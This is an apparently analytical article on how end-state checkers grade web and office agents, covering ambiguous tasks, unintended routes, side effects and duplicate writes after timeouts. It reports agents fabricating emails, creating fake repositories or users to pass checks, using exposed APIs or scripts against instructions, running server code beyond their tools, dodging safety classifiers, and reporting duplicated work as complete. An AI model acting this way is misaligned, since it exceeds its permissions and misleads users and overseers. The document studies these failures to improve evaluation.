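Task authors also fail to foresee some correct solutions. XLANG, the research group that maintains OSWorld, describes a task that asks the agent to join two CSV files but doesn't mention their header rows, so a correct checker has to accept every reasonable way of handling them. The group had also marked a task to change a code editor's background as impossible, but models then did it with an extension. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for checkers, includes valid end states that differ from the expected one, alongside failed runs.

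**Ambiguous instructions.** If a shop can refund a customer to a bank card or in store credit, the task "Cancel my pending order for the desk lamp" doesn't specify which one the customer wants. If the task's author had the card in mind, the check will fail every agent that chooses credit. Unlike the optional note, the refund method matters to the customer, so a check that accepts both could pass an agent that chose the one the customer didn't want. It is better to state the refund method in the task.

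A reference answer that was correct when written can become wrong later. Suppose an agent has to report how much a customer has spent this month, and the reference answer is 40 euros. The clone's orders keep their old dates after every reset, so an agent that does the task a month later should answer zero, but the checker will mark that answer wrong.

Data left over from an earlier run can also make a checker reject correct work. If a previous agent's cancellation has already raised the stock to 8, the next correct run raises it to 9, and a checker that tests for 8 rejects that run. Sometimes the environment never matched the task. One OSWorld task is to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data.

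A run can also fail at the end after the agent has done the work correctly. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find a driving time and had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step. It then tried to finish with badly formatted actions, and the harness recorded an error. Whether this is a false negative depends on whether the task includes delivering the answer, which it probably does for a customer waiting for a reply.

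### What a stricter check costs

Suppose the lamp checker looks for the letters "cancel" in the order's status. It accepts both "Cancelled" and "Canceled", but it also accepts "Cancellation refused". If the author requires exactly "Cancelled" instead, the checker rejects the refused cancellation, but it also rejects every correct run in a shop that writes "Canceled".

*Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent tested on WebArena, counts 176 WebArena tasks with string checks that require the answer to include certain text and 45 with checks that require an exact match. The inclusion checks can pass a wrong answer that happens to contain the right text, and the exact-match checks can fail a right answer over a trivial difference. The agent's developers replaced both with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges.

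In Lù and colleagues' figures, a GPT-4o judge rejected less correct work than rule-based checkers did but passed more failures. For every 100 runs that the experts judged successful, the rule-based checkers passed 56, along with about 11 failed runs. The GPT-4o judge, which read the agent's actions and the final page, passed 83 of the 100, along with about 36 failed runs. Newer models may well do better on both counts.

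Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. *TimeWarp* compares whole words, so "10" no longer matches inside "100", without rejecting any correct answers as a result. Comparing the lamp order's status code instead of its label would reject the refused cancellation and accept either spelling. On WorkArena, the rule-based checkers had 100% precision along with their 91.9% recall. But the experts recorded side effects separately from success, so the 100% doesn't show that the passing runs changed nothing else.

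Checking network traces makes grading stricter in one respect, but it can reject correct work by any agent that calls a site's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. Baya, for example, writes a program that makes these calls. When it creates a forum post, the post exists, but the browser never sends the form request that WebArena-Verified's trace check requires. In the lamp shop, an agent could cancel order 102 through the programming interface and leave exactly the right rows behind, and the trace checker would still fail it.

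The Baya paper therefore went back to checking answers and the resulting site state, and it gave each agent credit if any check suited to its way of working passed. Under this rule, a correct run fails only if every check rejects it, but a single lenient check can pass a wrong run. Requiring every check to pass lets fewer wrong runs through but rejects more correct ones. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of correct runs and their errors are independent, requiring all three to pass rejects about 14% of correct runs.

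## How can an agent reach the checked state by a route nobody intended?

An agent that cancels order 102 through the shop's programming interface can do the job correctly and still fail a trace check. An agent can also pass after skipping part of the job or doing something else entirely. An unintended route is a way of reaching a passing end state that the task's author did not foresee or want. Some of these routes are harmless, and a few are better than the one the author had in mind, but others do harm, such as leaving the customer without a refund.

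### The staff page in the lamp shop

Suppose the lamp shop has a page at `shop/admin/orders/102` where employees correct mistakes in an order. The agent finds the page, picks "cancelled" from the drop-down menu for the status and clicks Save.

The shop's developers built the staff page for fixing wrong entries, so it writes only the values in the form. Unlike the normal page, it doesn't trigger the refund or the restocking. After the agent clicks Save, order 102 is cancelled, but the stock is still 7 and the customer hasn't got the 40 euros back.

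```
pass if order 102 has status "cancelled"
```

This check passes the run. The next table shows how the five lamp checkers described earlier would grade the staff-page run and three other routes. "Terminal" means the agent sends the request from a command line instead of the browser.

| Route | Page | Record | Whole database | Diff tests | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types the address of order 102, then clicks Cancel | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
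| Runs a script in the page that sends the cancel request | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Calls the shop's cancel operation from a terminal | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Sets the status on the staff page | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The trace checker fails both the staff-page run and the terminal run, even though the terminal run left exactly the right rows. The whole-database comparison and the diff tests distinguish the two runs because they check for the refund. None of the five checkers detects the script. The browser sends the same request whether a click or a script triggers it, so the trace is the same.

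Whether a route skips the refund depends on where the developers put the refund code. If it is in the code that handles the customer's cancel request, only that request issues a refund. If it is a database rule that runs whenever an order's status changes, changing the status on the staff page would trigger it too. An agent usually can't see which applies, but a tester with a clone can find out by changing the status on the staff page and looking at the state diff.

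### Kinds of route

An agent can type an address instead of clicking through a series of menus. In ServiceNow, for example, the conditions of a filtered list can go in the address as a parameter. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with both a browser and a terminal that made 30 to 50 browser calls to work the filter menus, often until it ran out of turns. An agent with only a terminal built the equivalent query in a few calls. Both methods pass a check that looks at the resulting list or its address. Similarly, the GitLab task "Open my todos page" in *WebArena Verified* requires the trace to show a visit to `/dashboard/todos`, and typing that address produces the same kind of request as clicking the menu item.

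Typed addresses are riskier when they include parameters. Suppose the shop's cancellation form offers a choice between a refund and store credit, and puts the choice in the address. An agent that writes the address itself could omit the choice or enter a value the form doesn't offer. It would also skip any warning on the pages in between, such as a notice that the warehouse has already packed the lamp.

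An agent can use a staff or administration page only if its account can open it, and test accounts often have broad rights because that is convenient for whoever sets up the clone. The demonstration setup in *WebArena Verified* logs in to GitLab as `root`, the built-in administrator. Ten of the ServiceNow tasks that Bechard and colleagues used require the agent to impersonate another user, which is an administrator feature, so the agent needs an administrator account.

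Many applications also have a programming interface (API), which lets other programs read and change their data without a browser. Some API operations correspond to a business action, such as "cancel order 102". Others can update any field of any record, much like the staff page. An agent that uses a general update operation to set the status of order 102 to "cancelled" might not trigger the refund, but either kind of operation satisfies a status-only check.

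Even an agent that looks like an ordinary browser agent can run scripts in the page if the harness allows it. The browser agents that Bechard and colleagues tested had 21 tools, one of which ran JavaScript. A script can click a button that the page has hidden or disabled. It can also change what the page displays without saving anything, so a checker that reads the agent's own screen would accept a change that was never saved. On REAL's replica sites, a script could in principle write the expected values into the browser's local storage without going through the checkout. WorkArena's monitor for unrequested edits can also miss a value that a script assigns directly, because direct assignment doesn't normally cause the event that triggers the monitor.

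The last kind of route changes the data that the check relies on. Suppose the lamp checker looks for leftovers instead of testing order 102 by number:

```
pass if no pending order contains a product named "desk lamp"
```

An agent with access to the product catalog could rename the lamp to "table lamp". Order 102 would still be pending, the query would find nothing, and the run would pass. The agent could also delete the order. If a task asks an agent to tag an issue that doesn't exist, the agent could create the issue and then tag it. An agent that reads the expected answer from an exposed file exploits a different weakness, since it doesn't touch the application's data.

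### Do agents take these routes?

In one documented case, an agent working in a simulated software company had to ask a particular colleague a question through RocketChat, a team chat application. It couldn't find the colleague, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The researchers who built the simulation cite this as an example of agents inventing fake shortcuts that skip the hard part of a task. They don't say how they graded the run. A check that only looked for a message to a user with the right name would have passed it, although the intended colleague never received the question.

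Anthropic tested for this kind of behavior and reported the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's safety and capability tests. The testers edited desktop and web environments to make the intended solution impossible, and planted an obviously unwanted workaround, such as a hidden API endpoint or credentials that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 used the workaround slightly less often than Opus 4.5 did.

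However, it frequently found workarounds of its own, even when its instructions discouraged them. Earlier models had not done this against instructions. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, in a web interface for managing code, it created the repository and an issue to tag. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself from invented information and sent it. It also frequently got around broken web pages by running JavaScript or by calling APIs that the testers had exposed by accident, although its instructions said to use only the graphical interface.

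A simple end-state check could pass the first two, because a repository of the right name would contain a tagged issue and an email would have gone to the right address. But the user would have an empty repository and an email with made-up contents.

Anthropic plots one combined rate for all these workarounds, so the figure doesn't show how often the model used a script or an API. The tasks were also impossible by design. An agent has much less reason to bypass a page that works, so the rate on ordinary tasks is probably lower.

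In another confirmed case, which arose on ordinary tasks, Bechard and colleagues gave some agents a fixed catalog of tools for ServiceNow, such as one for creating an incident. On 12 tasks, no tool gave access to the data the agent needed. None of the tools was meant for running code, but the agent used one to create a script include, which is code that ServiceNow stores and runs on its server. This let the agent reach the data with the full privileges of its account.

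Some evidence on how often this happens comes from everyday use rather than cloned websites. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. Most completions presumably involve no obstacle, so the rate could be far higher on tasks where the proper route is blocked, and the figure should not be taken as the rate at which agents cheat on end-state checks.

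None of these sources reports how often agents pass a web clone's check by an unintended route. Dong and colleagues audited only runs graded as fails, so their audit can't supply that figure. They do warn that checking outcomes alone can reward a result that looks correct but comes from an invalid shortcut. Agents clearly take such routes, but it is not known how much this inflates published scores.

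### Browser, tool-catalog and terminal agents under the same checks

Outcome checks can also compare agents that work in different ways. Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow did this in a study of StarShell, their terminal agent, using 729 tasks: 330 on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab and 207 on ERPNext, a system for managing sales, purchasing and stock. The ServiceNow and GitLab tasks are adapted from WorkArena and WebArena, which were built for browser agents.

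The browser agent clicked through pages. The tool-catalog agent could use only a fixed set of operations (83 on ServiceNow, 81 on GitLab and 7 on ERPNext). The terminal agent wrote commands and sent requests to the applications' APIs. In each comparison, all three ran on the same language model.

The same checks graded all three. The checker queried ServiceNow and GitLab through their APIs and queried ERPNext's database. It did this both before and after each run, to make sure the task wouldn't pass if the agent did nothing. Every task started from a fixed snapshot of the application. These checks test whether the requested state exists, not whether anything else changed.

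| Model | Browser | Terminal | Tool catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) | 39.2% ($0.58) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) | 32.9% ($0.51) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) | 38.8% ($0.23) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) | 37.1% ($0.11) |

The figures in brackets are the average cost per task. With Opus 4.6, the browser agent led the terminal agent by about nine tasks out of 729. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 percentage points, so this is a tie, and the terminal agent cost less than a third as much. With Gemini, the terminal agent was clearly ahead.

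The tool-catalog agent scored low mostly because its catalog lacked the necessary tools. For 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, no tool in the catalog could do the job. On the 444 tasks that all three kinds of agent could in principle complete, the tool-catalog agent with Opus 4.6 rose to 60.0%, still well below the other two at almost 79%. Bechard and colleagues also tried an agent with no terminal and a single tool that could send any request to the API. With Opus 4.6, it scored 79.2% at $0.25 per task. This suggests that most of the terminal agent's advantage over the tool catalog comes from unrestricted access to the API, and that the command line matters less.

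Agents with equal scores can differ in which tasks they solve. With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Both solved 188. Some of this difference is chance, since the same agent would also solve a somewhat different set on a second attempt, but some is systematic. Averaged over the four models, the terminal agent was better at creating records through forms (89% against 67%). On the ten impersonation tasks, the browser agent scored 95% and the terminal agent scored zero.

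In the impersonation failures, the terminal agent sent a request to what looked like the right API address and received status 200, but nothing happened because ServiceNow tracks impersonation through the browser's cookies. The browser agent could impersonate a user with two clicks. A checker that relied on the status code would have passed the terminal agent.

According to Bechard and colleagues, *Beyond Browsing* (Song et al., 2025) found that agents on WebArena did better with API access than with browsing alone, and best with both. The StarShell results only partly match this. Three of the four models did about equally well with a browser and with a terminal. Having both helped Opus 4.6, which reached 81.4%, but Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.0% with both, no better than with either one alone. Sonnet often used the browser for work that the terminal would have done faster. One possible reason for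 the difference between the studies is that newer models are better at browsing, so they gain less from an API. The tasks and checks also changed, so the two studies alone can't confirm this.

A benchmark's users can't tell from an end-state score how the agent worked. A leaderboard that mixes browser and terminal agents may rank them fairly on getting office tasks done but still mislead someone who wants to know which model is best at operating a web page.

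### When is an unforeseen route a fault?

The case for accepting any route is the same as the case for grading outcomes. People use bookmarks and keyboard shortcuts, and nobody calls that cheating. Bechard and colleagues recommend using the API by default wherever it is good enough, with the browser as a fallback. They also want software makers to make every on-screen action available through the API. If they are right, a checker that requires clicks favors slower, more expensive agents.

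In one airline benchmark, the rules don't allow changes to a basic economy booking, so the agent is supposed to refuse such a request. According to Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), the model instead upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights. Anthropic calls this "insightful (and legitimate)". A checker that passes only an unchanged booking would fail this solution.

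Anthropic has an interest in this judgment, since it is praising its own model. But the airline permits every step the model took, and the customer got what they asked for, presumably after paying for the upgrade. If the airline sells basic economy tickets cheaply because they can't be changed, it may see this as a loophole. In that case it should change its rules to close it, because an employee who offered the same solution wouldn't have broken any of the current ones.

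One objection to accepting every route is that the benchmark may then fail to measure the skill it was meant to measure. Some software has no API, or has one that covers only part of what users can do on screen. Bechard and colleagues mention ServiceNow's drag-and-drop workflow editor, which agents can't operate through the public API. A company with such software learns little from a score that an agent earned through an API.

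Several StarShell tasks ask the agent to go to a particular page. A terminal agent has no browser, so the checker accepts the right address in the agent's final message. This is a reasonable way to compare the agents, but it turns a test of navigation into a test of finding an address. Bechard and colleagues say that their ServiceNow and GitLab scores aren't comparable to published WorkArena and WebArena results.

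This objection affects how to read the score but doesn't make the route wrong. Publishing separate results for browser agents and API agents addresses most of it.

Taking a forbidden route is more serious. When Opus 4.6 called an exposed API after being told to use only the graphical interface, it was at fault whether or not the final records were correct. The person who wrote that instruction may have had a reason the agent couldn't see. For example, the API might bypass a log that the company needs for its accounts. An end-state check usually can't catch this kind of fault, just as it usually can't catch violations of the shop policies in τ-bench.

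The last objection is that shortcuts skip business rules, as the staff page skips the refund. Stronger checks would address much of this. If the checker tests the refund and the stock, the staff-page run fails because its outcome is wrong, regardless of the route. But some rules have effects outside the database. The proper cancellation might email the customer, trigger a refund through a payment company, or wait for a manager's approval. A clone may leave these steps out, and then no check of its data can show that they are missing. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own tasks, which don't include chains of business rules where one change triggers others.

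Web pages also carry information that an API may leave out. The terminal agent recorded in its own notes on ERPNext that setting the field `so_required` to 1 allows invoices without a sales order. The name suggests the opposite, so an agent that relied on the name alone could switch off the control it was supposed to switch on.

These arguments suggest judging a route by whether the person the agent works for could have used it, whether anyone forbade it, and whether it leaves the same records and sets off the same effects as the normal route. By these criteria, three cases that might look difficult are fairly clear.

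Typing the address of order 102 is legitimate, because the customer could open the same page from a bookmark and the agent still has to press the cancel button. WebArena provides an action for going to an address, so agents are clearly expected to use it. Typing an address is not legitimate if the agent puts in values that the page would not have let the customer choose. It is also not legitimate if the task specifically tests finding things through menus, in which case the task's author should say so.

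An agent can legitimately cancel an order through a documented API if it has its own valid access, nobody has restricted it to the browser, and it calls the operation meant for cancelling orders. If the trace checker fails such a run, the result is a false negative. Using a general update operation to change only the order's status is a fault, for the same reason as on the staff page.

The agent is wrong to use the staff page in the lamp task, and would be even if the page issued the refund. It is working for a customer, who has no right to edit orders as an employee. The tester made a mistake by letting the test account open the page, but that doesn't give the customer permission to use it. If the task came from a shop employee, the staff page might be the right tool, and the agent's only fault would be leaving out the refund and the restocking.

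Some people would be more lenient about the customer's case, arguing that an agent can reasonably assume it may use any page its account can open. This argument is somewhat convincing when the instructions don't cover the page and it looks like any other, but less so when the address contains `admin` and the page shows other customers' orders.

### What it costs to close a route

The most direct remedy for the staff page is to give the test account only a customer's rights, so that the page won't open and the agent has to cancel the order properly. Bechard and colleagues regard the account's credentials as the main point of control for the same reason. They recommend limiting each account to one role and giving it read-only access for tasks that only involve looking things up.

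Limiting each account's rights takes extra setup, since a benchmark needs an account for each role and has to assign the right one to each task. If an account's rights are too narrow, the task becomes impossible and the agent is unfairly marked as failing. The impersonation tasks, for instance, need an administrator account. Narrow rights also don't stop an agent from using a script or an API call to do something the account allows, though there is usually little reason to object to that.

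Limiting the agent's tools instead of its rights can backfire, as it did in the 12 tasks with the script include. The tool catalog was narrow, but the account behind it had broad rights, and the agent ended up running code on the server, which is harder to audit than the request it replaced. Restricting which commands a terminal agent may type is also a weak safeguard. The agent can reach the entire API with `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, or, if `curl` is blocked, with a short script it writes itself.

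Blocking particular addresses works better when the tester does it outside the agent's reach. Bechard and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container, an isolated environment that can connect only to the application. Its requests would go through a proxy, a program that adds the password to each request and refuses any request that isn't on an approved list. The agent would never see the password, and the tester would get a complete log. This is only a proposal, and their own setup lets the agent read the login details. They also ran no tests with agents that were trying to get around restrictions.

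In the lamp shop, such a proxy could refuse the general update operation and every address that begins with `shop/admin`. It could not refuse the cancel request, because the normal page sends the same request when the customer clicks the button. In many modern applications, pages call the same API that outside programs use, so blocking the API may break the pages. Someone also has to keep the proxy's list up to date, and an omission can either open a route or block a legitimate one. The list might take an hour to write for a small shop, but it would be a large project for ServiceNow.

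Applications sometimes make a route harder by accident, as ServiceNow did by tying impersonation to browser cookies. None of the agents in the study worked out how to capture and reuse the cookies, but this obstacle isn't a reliable safeguard because a more capable model may well do so.

Testers can use the network trace to require that the agent took the normal route. For the lamp task, the trace checker could require a visit to the order page followed by a cancel request from that page. This check catches the staff-page run without any changes to the account, and testers can apply it to old recordings. But it also fails correct work done through the API, can't distinguish a script from a click, and stops working if an update to the shop changes the address of the cancel request. A required status of 200 doesn't prove that the change was saved, as the impersonation tasks showed. Trace requirements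 make most sense when the instructions restrict the route, because the route is then part of the task.

A tester should tell the agent which routes to use, because doing so takes almost no effort and it is hard to call a route forbidden without an instruction. This won't always work: Opus 4.6 went around broken pages despite being told not to. If the aim is purely to test clicking and typing, the harness can remove the tools for running scripts and opening URLs directly. The result then describes a more limited agent than the ones people use, which may be acceptable in a test of one skill.

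The best way to catch skipped business rules is to check the records that the proper route creates. In the lamp shop, these are the 40-euro refund and the stock count of 8. Many shops would also keep an order history with an entry such as "cancelled by customer". A check on the refund and the stock fails the staff-page run and passes the typed-address, script and API runs, which matches the judgments above.

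Whoever writes the check has to know what the application does behind the scenes, which takes more work than reading the task, and has to decide which records matter. If the check requires the "cancelled by customer" entry, it may fail an API call that the shop logs as "cancelled through API", even though the customer got the same result. An agent with staff rights could also create the refund and correct the stock by hand. Both would pass the check, and only the account's rights or the order history would show that anything unusual had happened.

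## What do end-state checks miss when the task is done but something else changes?

Suppose two agents both cancel the desk lamp order. One of them also cancels order 103, so the customer never gets the kettle. The other sends the cancel request twice, and the shop refunds the 40 euros twice. The checker contains only the postcondition:

```
pass if order 102 has status "cancelled"
     and a 40-euro refund for order 102 exists
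```

Both runs pass. The check would catch an agent that did nothing, cancelled the wrong order or skipped the refund. But it doesn't cover order 103, and it tests only that a refund exists, so it passes whether the shop issued one or two.

A comparison of the whole database would fail both runs. AppWorld and WorkArena use narrower checks, so they catch such runs only if those checks cover the additional change.

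### Planting errors in correct runs

Abrich tested this with a method borrowed from mutation testing, in which programmers plant a fault in a program to see whether its tests detect it. To test the checker in the same way, Abrich made one change by hand to a correct run, the benchmark's reference solution. A program then replayed the edited run from a fresh start, and the benchmark's unmodified checker graded it.

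Some edits removed part of the work or introduced an error, for example by dropping the last write or changing an amount. Others kept all the work and added something, by repeating the last write or filling in a form field that the task didn't mention. Abrich also gave each checker correct runs of a slightly different task, such as the same payment to another person.

An edit can be harmless, so a pass doesn't prove that the checker made a mistake. For example, liking a song twice may leave only one like. So before the checker ran, a separate program read the saved data. For AppWorld, it counted the rows the run added, changed or removed in each table and compared the counts with those of the correct run. For WorkArena, it fetched the saved record and checked the requested fields and the extra field. Abrich counted a pass as a false positive only if the saved data confirmed the error.

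| Planted error | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Work missing or wrong | 168 runs, none passed | 93 runs, 9 passed, none confirmed as errors |
| Unrequested change | 48 runs, 39 passed, 6 confirmed as errors | 36 runs, all passed, all confirmed as errors |
| Correct run of a task that differs in one detail | 43 runs, none passed | 75 runs, none passed |

The nine WorkArena passes in the first row were harmless because each edit skipped a field whose default was already the requested value, so the saved record was correct. Every confirmed false positive therefore involved an unrequested change. Both checkers tested the requested work well, at least against these edits, but did not fully test what should have stayed the same.

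### Duplicate writes in AppWorld

The 48 AppWorld tasks come from 16 templates, with three tasks each. Repeating the last write produced 39 passes, but in 33 of them the repeat added no counted write. These were mostly actions such as following an artist or moving a file, which probably have no effect the second time. Abrich leaves these passes unconfirmed because the counters record the number of writes but not the values saved.

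In five templates, the repeated write did change the data. The tests rejected the repeat in three of these (sending a text message, making a Venmo payment and compressing a folder) and accepted it in two, so they missed the duplicate in 6 of the 15 runs that produced one.

One of the two templates is the work dinner task, whose tests match payment requests by receiver and so merge a duplicate with the original, even though the coworker gets two requests and two notifications for the same share. The other asks the agent to add songs to a queue. Its tests compare the songs as sets, which ignore repeats, so a song queued twice looks the same as one queued once.

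Abrich repaired copies of the tests by adding one assertion per template. The dinner tests then required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, and the song tests required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends counting records this way, so these two gaps look like oversights in particular tests.

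A count assertion added to reject duplicates might also reject correct work that differs from the reference solution. To test for this, Abrich regraded 17 older runs by real agents on four of the six tasks. The original tests had passed 13 of them, and the new assertions rejected none of the 13. In one of those runs, the agent had also started playing music, which nobody had asked for. That run still passed, so the new assertions can miss unrequested changes other than duplicates.

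Runs with these duplicates score the same as correct runs, so an auditor who looks for suspiciously high scores won't find them. A training method that used these tests as its reward would reward both kinds of run equally.

### Extra fields in WorkArena

WorkArena defends against unrequested edits with a page script that sets a flag when a field outside the task changes. Abrich tested it by filling one extra field on a form, such as an incident's category or assigned team. An unrequested team assignment could send the incident to the wrong people.

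Each edited run had a matching correct run that filled only the requested fields. In all 36 pairs that finished and passed Abrich's validity checks, the checker gave both runs full reward when called once after submission. The edited run's saved record contained the extra value every time, but the flag was unset when the checker read it.

BrowserGym normally calls the checker after every step, so Abrich repeated the test on the same 12 fields, calling the checker after each field.

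| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | first | 12 | all failed before submission |
| Drop-down menu | last | 4 | all failed before submission |
| Text, or a link to another record | last | 8 | all received full reward |

The probable cause is that a text field sets the flag only when the cursor leaves it. For the last field, that happens on the click that submits the form, just before the next page erases the flag. Abrich's readings fit this explanation. Just before submission, the flag was set in all four drop-down runs and in none of the eight others, and after submission it was gone in all 12. However, in two other runs, both involving the incident category, the flag survived submission and the checker rejected the run, which Abrich can't explain. A repaired copy of the checker that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited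 runs and passed all 12 correct ones.

An agent could easily fill an unrequested text field last without intending to avoid the check. It might complete the requested fields, notice an empty box for notes and add something helpful before submitting.

Abrich also cites a report that a user filed on WorkArena's GitHub page in July 2026. The user read the source code and concluded, without a run to confirm it, that the check for record-deletion tasks would accept a run that also deletes unrelated records. This is the same kind of error as the kettle error, and possibly worse, because a cancelled order at least leaves a row that someone can correct.

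### Limits of the audit

Abrich chose the edits after reading the checkers' code, targeting places where a gap looked likely. The edits show that the gaps exist, but not how often a checker passes bad runs in ordinary use. The difference between the two kinds of error also partly reflects where Abrich looked.

The run counts overstate the independent evidence. Three tasks from one template use the same tests and almost always get the same verdict, so the six AppWorld duplicates amount to two findings. The 36 WorkArena runs cover 12 fields on two kinds of form, with three runs per field. Abrich tried only one kind of unrequested change in AppWorld, a repeated write, so the audit doesn't show whether AppWorld's tests would catch an agent that did something unrelated to the task.

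Abrich scheduled 84 WorkArena pairs, but 48 remain unresolved and don't count for or against the checker. In 27 of these, WorkArena generated a new serial number for each copy of the task, so the two runs in a pair weren't comparable. In the other 21, the extra field was hidden, disabled or read-only.

An earlier version of the paper counted nine more WorkArena false positives. Abrich withdrew them after finding that the test program had overwritten the serial number the checker expected.

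Abrich also founded OpenAdapt.AI, a company that makes open-source software that automates graphical interfaces, including tools that check whether an action had its intended effect. It benefits if people believe that existing checks are weak. The code and evidence are public, and most of the AppWorld findings are easy to verify by reading two tests.

Abrich and Sun (2026) provide similar evidence. They edited the saved end states of runs from three benchmarks and reran the official checkers on them. The checkers rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits, and all ten they missed were unrequested changes in ToolSandbox. The sampled AppWorld edits included no unrequested changes.

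### How often do agents change something extra?

A gap in a checker distorts scores only if agents make the mistake that it fails to catch. AppWorld's makers published the runs of their original 2024 agents, and Abrich searched them for repeated payment requests. Of the 249 runs that created a request, 29 sent the same one twice, and in 6 of those the database ended up with two identical new requests. All 29 runs failed, so none received an undeserved pass. In nine of them, one of the failed tests required exactly one new request. The published runs come from different tasks than the ones Abrich audited, and the models are now old.

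The checks in Bechard and colleagues' study of ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext test only whether the requested state exists, so they looked separately for unrequested changes. They examined every request that could change data in 2,911 runs by the terminal agent and 2,914 by the agent with a fixed tool catalog. They left out the browser agent because a recorded click that submits a form looks the same as one that opens a menu.

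| | Terminal agent | Tool-catalog agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one write request | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Write requests per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Write requests that the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Two records created when the task asked for one | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Writes on tasks that asked only for information | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |

The terminal agent sent far more write requests, but many were retries after the platform had refused an earlier request, for example because it was badly formatted. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent changed.

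Actual duplicates were rare, appearing in two of 200 runs (1%), though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below 1% to nearly 4%. In one of the two runs, the agent created two problem records, PRB0040003 and PRB0040004, when the task asked for one. The run still counted as a success because the checker tested only whether a matching record existed.

The clearest unrequested change came from a GitLab task that asked the agent to read the token for an RSS feed, a secret string in the feed's address. Three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one, which would stop updates for anyone subscribed through the old address. A checker that looked up the current token after the run and compared it with the agent's answer would pass an agent that had replaced the token and reported the new one.

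Bechard and colleagues audited the requests and the platform's responses, not the data. When an application has rules that react to a request, as the lamp shop does when it issues a refund, a single permitted request can change many records, and the audit would count one write. The tasks in the study were also short, and each involved one application. The researchers expect side effects to matter more on harder tasks, which seems right, since an agent has more chances to change the wrong thing in a longer run.

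### Writing twice after a timeout

Duplicates probably happen most often because an agent retries a request that it thinks may have failed. Suppose the agent asks the shop to cancel order 102 and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have got lost or may still be waiting in a queue, or the shop may have cancelled the order but its reply got lost. If the agent sends the request again, it may cause a second refund, but if it doesn't, the order may still arrive.

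*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated environment with six services, such as billing, email and ticketing. Li made a chosen request fail in a particular way and kept a ledger of every change each service made, including changes the agent later undid. Li told the agents to perform each action exactly once and tested nine models over 25,930 runs.

The results depended on whether the agent could find out what had happened. When the service had carried out the request but the reply was missing, six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They looked for the record before trying again. Two weaker models checked less reliably and duplicated the action in 18% of runs.

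When the original request was still pending, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They looked for the record, found nothing, and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

Li proves that checking the application's state before resending a timed-out request can't always prevent a duplicate action. Suppose the original request never takes effect in one situation, but takes effect after a delay of δ in another. A strategy that always completes the task within time T in the first situation must resend the request. The agent sees the same thing in both situations until the delayed request's effect becomes visible. So if δ is longer than T plus any lag before a saved change becomes visible, the agent also resends the request in the second situation, and the action happens twice.

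The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can stay in transit, so that it can wait that long and check again before deciding what to do. When requests were delayed by a fixed 90 seconds, a program that made agents wait 120 seconds before checking raised the share of runs without duplicates or missing work to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised that share only to 84%.

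The better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request per label, so resending a request is harmless. In the basic setup, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. When Li allowed them on every write, agents attached them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

In another kind of fault, the network delivered a single request twice, but the agent received an ordinary success message. The strong models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of these runs, and only a key attached to the request in advance could have prevented it. Software around the agent can also cause duplicates. When Li added a layer that silently retried failed requests, as many programming libraries do, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A checker should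 still fail a run that ends with a duplicate, because the customer has paid twice, but the failure reflects the service or the harness more than the model.

These runs also show how many duplicates a check of the requested records alone can miss. In one of Li's experiments, where every run contained a fault, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task in 100% of runs by a standard that required enough of the requested records and no damage to others. It did everything exactly once in only 77% of runs. In the other 23%, it performed some action too many times.

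The agent's own report doesn't help much in detecting duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed nothing as uncertain, although the final report form had a place for that.

Some duplicates disappear before the run ends. An agent might charge a customer twice, notice, and refund one charge. Li counts this as a duplicate because the customer was charged twice for a while. A checker that totals the customer's payments at the end finds the right amount. A state diff would reveal the mistake if the billing service keeps rows for both charges and the refund. If the service deletes the extra charge, only a record of events during the run would show the mistake.

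The agents duplicated nothing when the network worked normally. Most clones answer every request promptly, so this kind of side effect will rarely appear in their scores. An agent that makes no duplicates on a clone may still pay a bill twice when the real service is slow. Every fault in Li's tests, by contrast, was deliberate, so the rates measure how agents respond to a timeout but not how often they will encounter one.

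Removing the instruction to do everything exactly once also raised the duplicate rate, from 12% to 22%, for faults that the agent could resolve by looking. Most of the increase came from the weaker models. Real users seldom give such an instruction.

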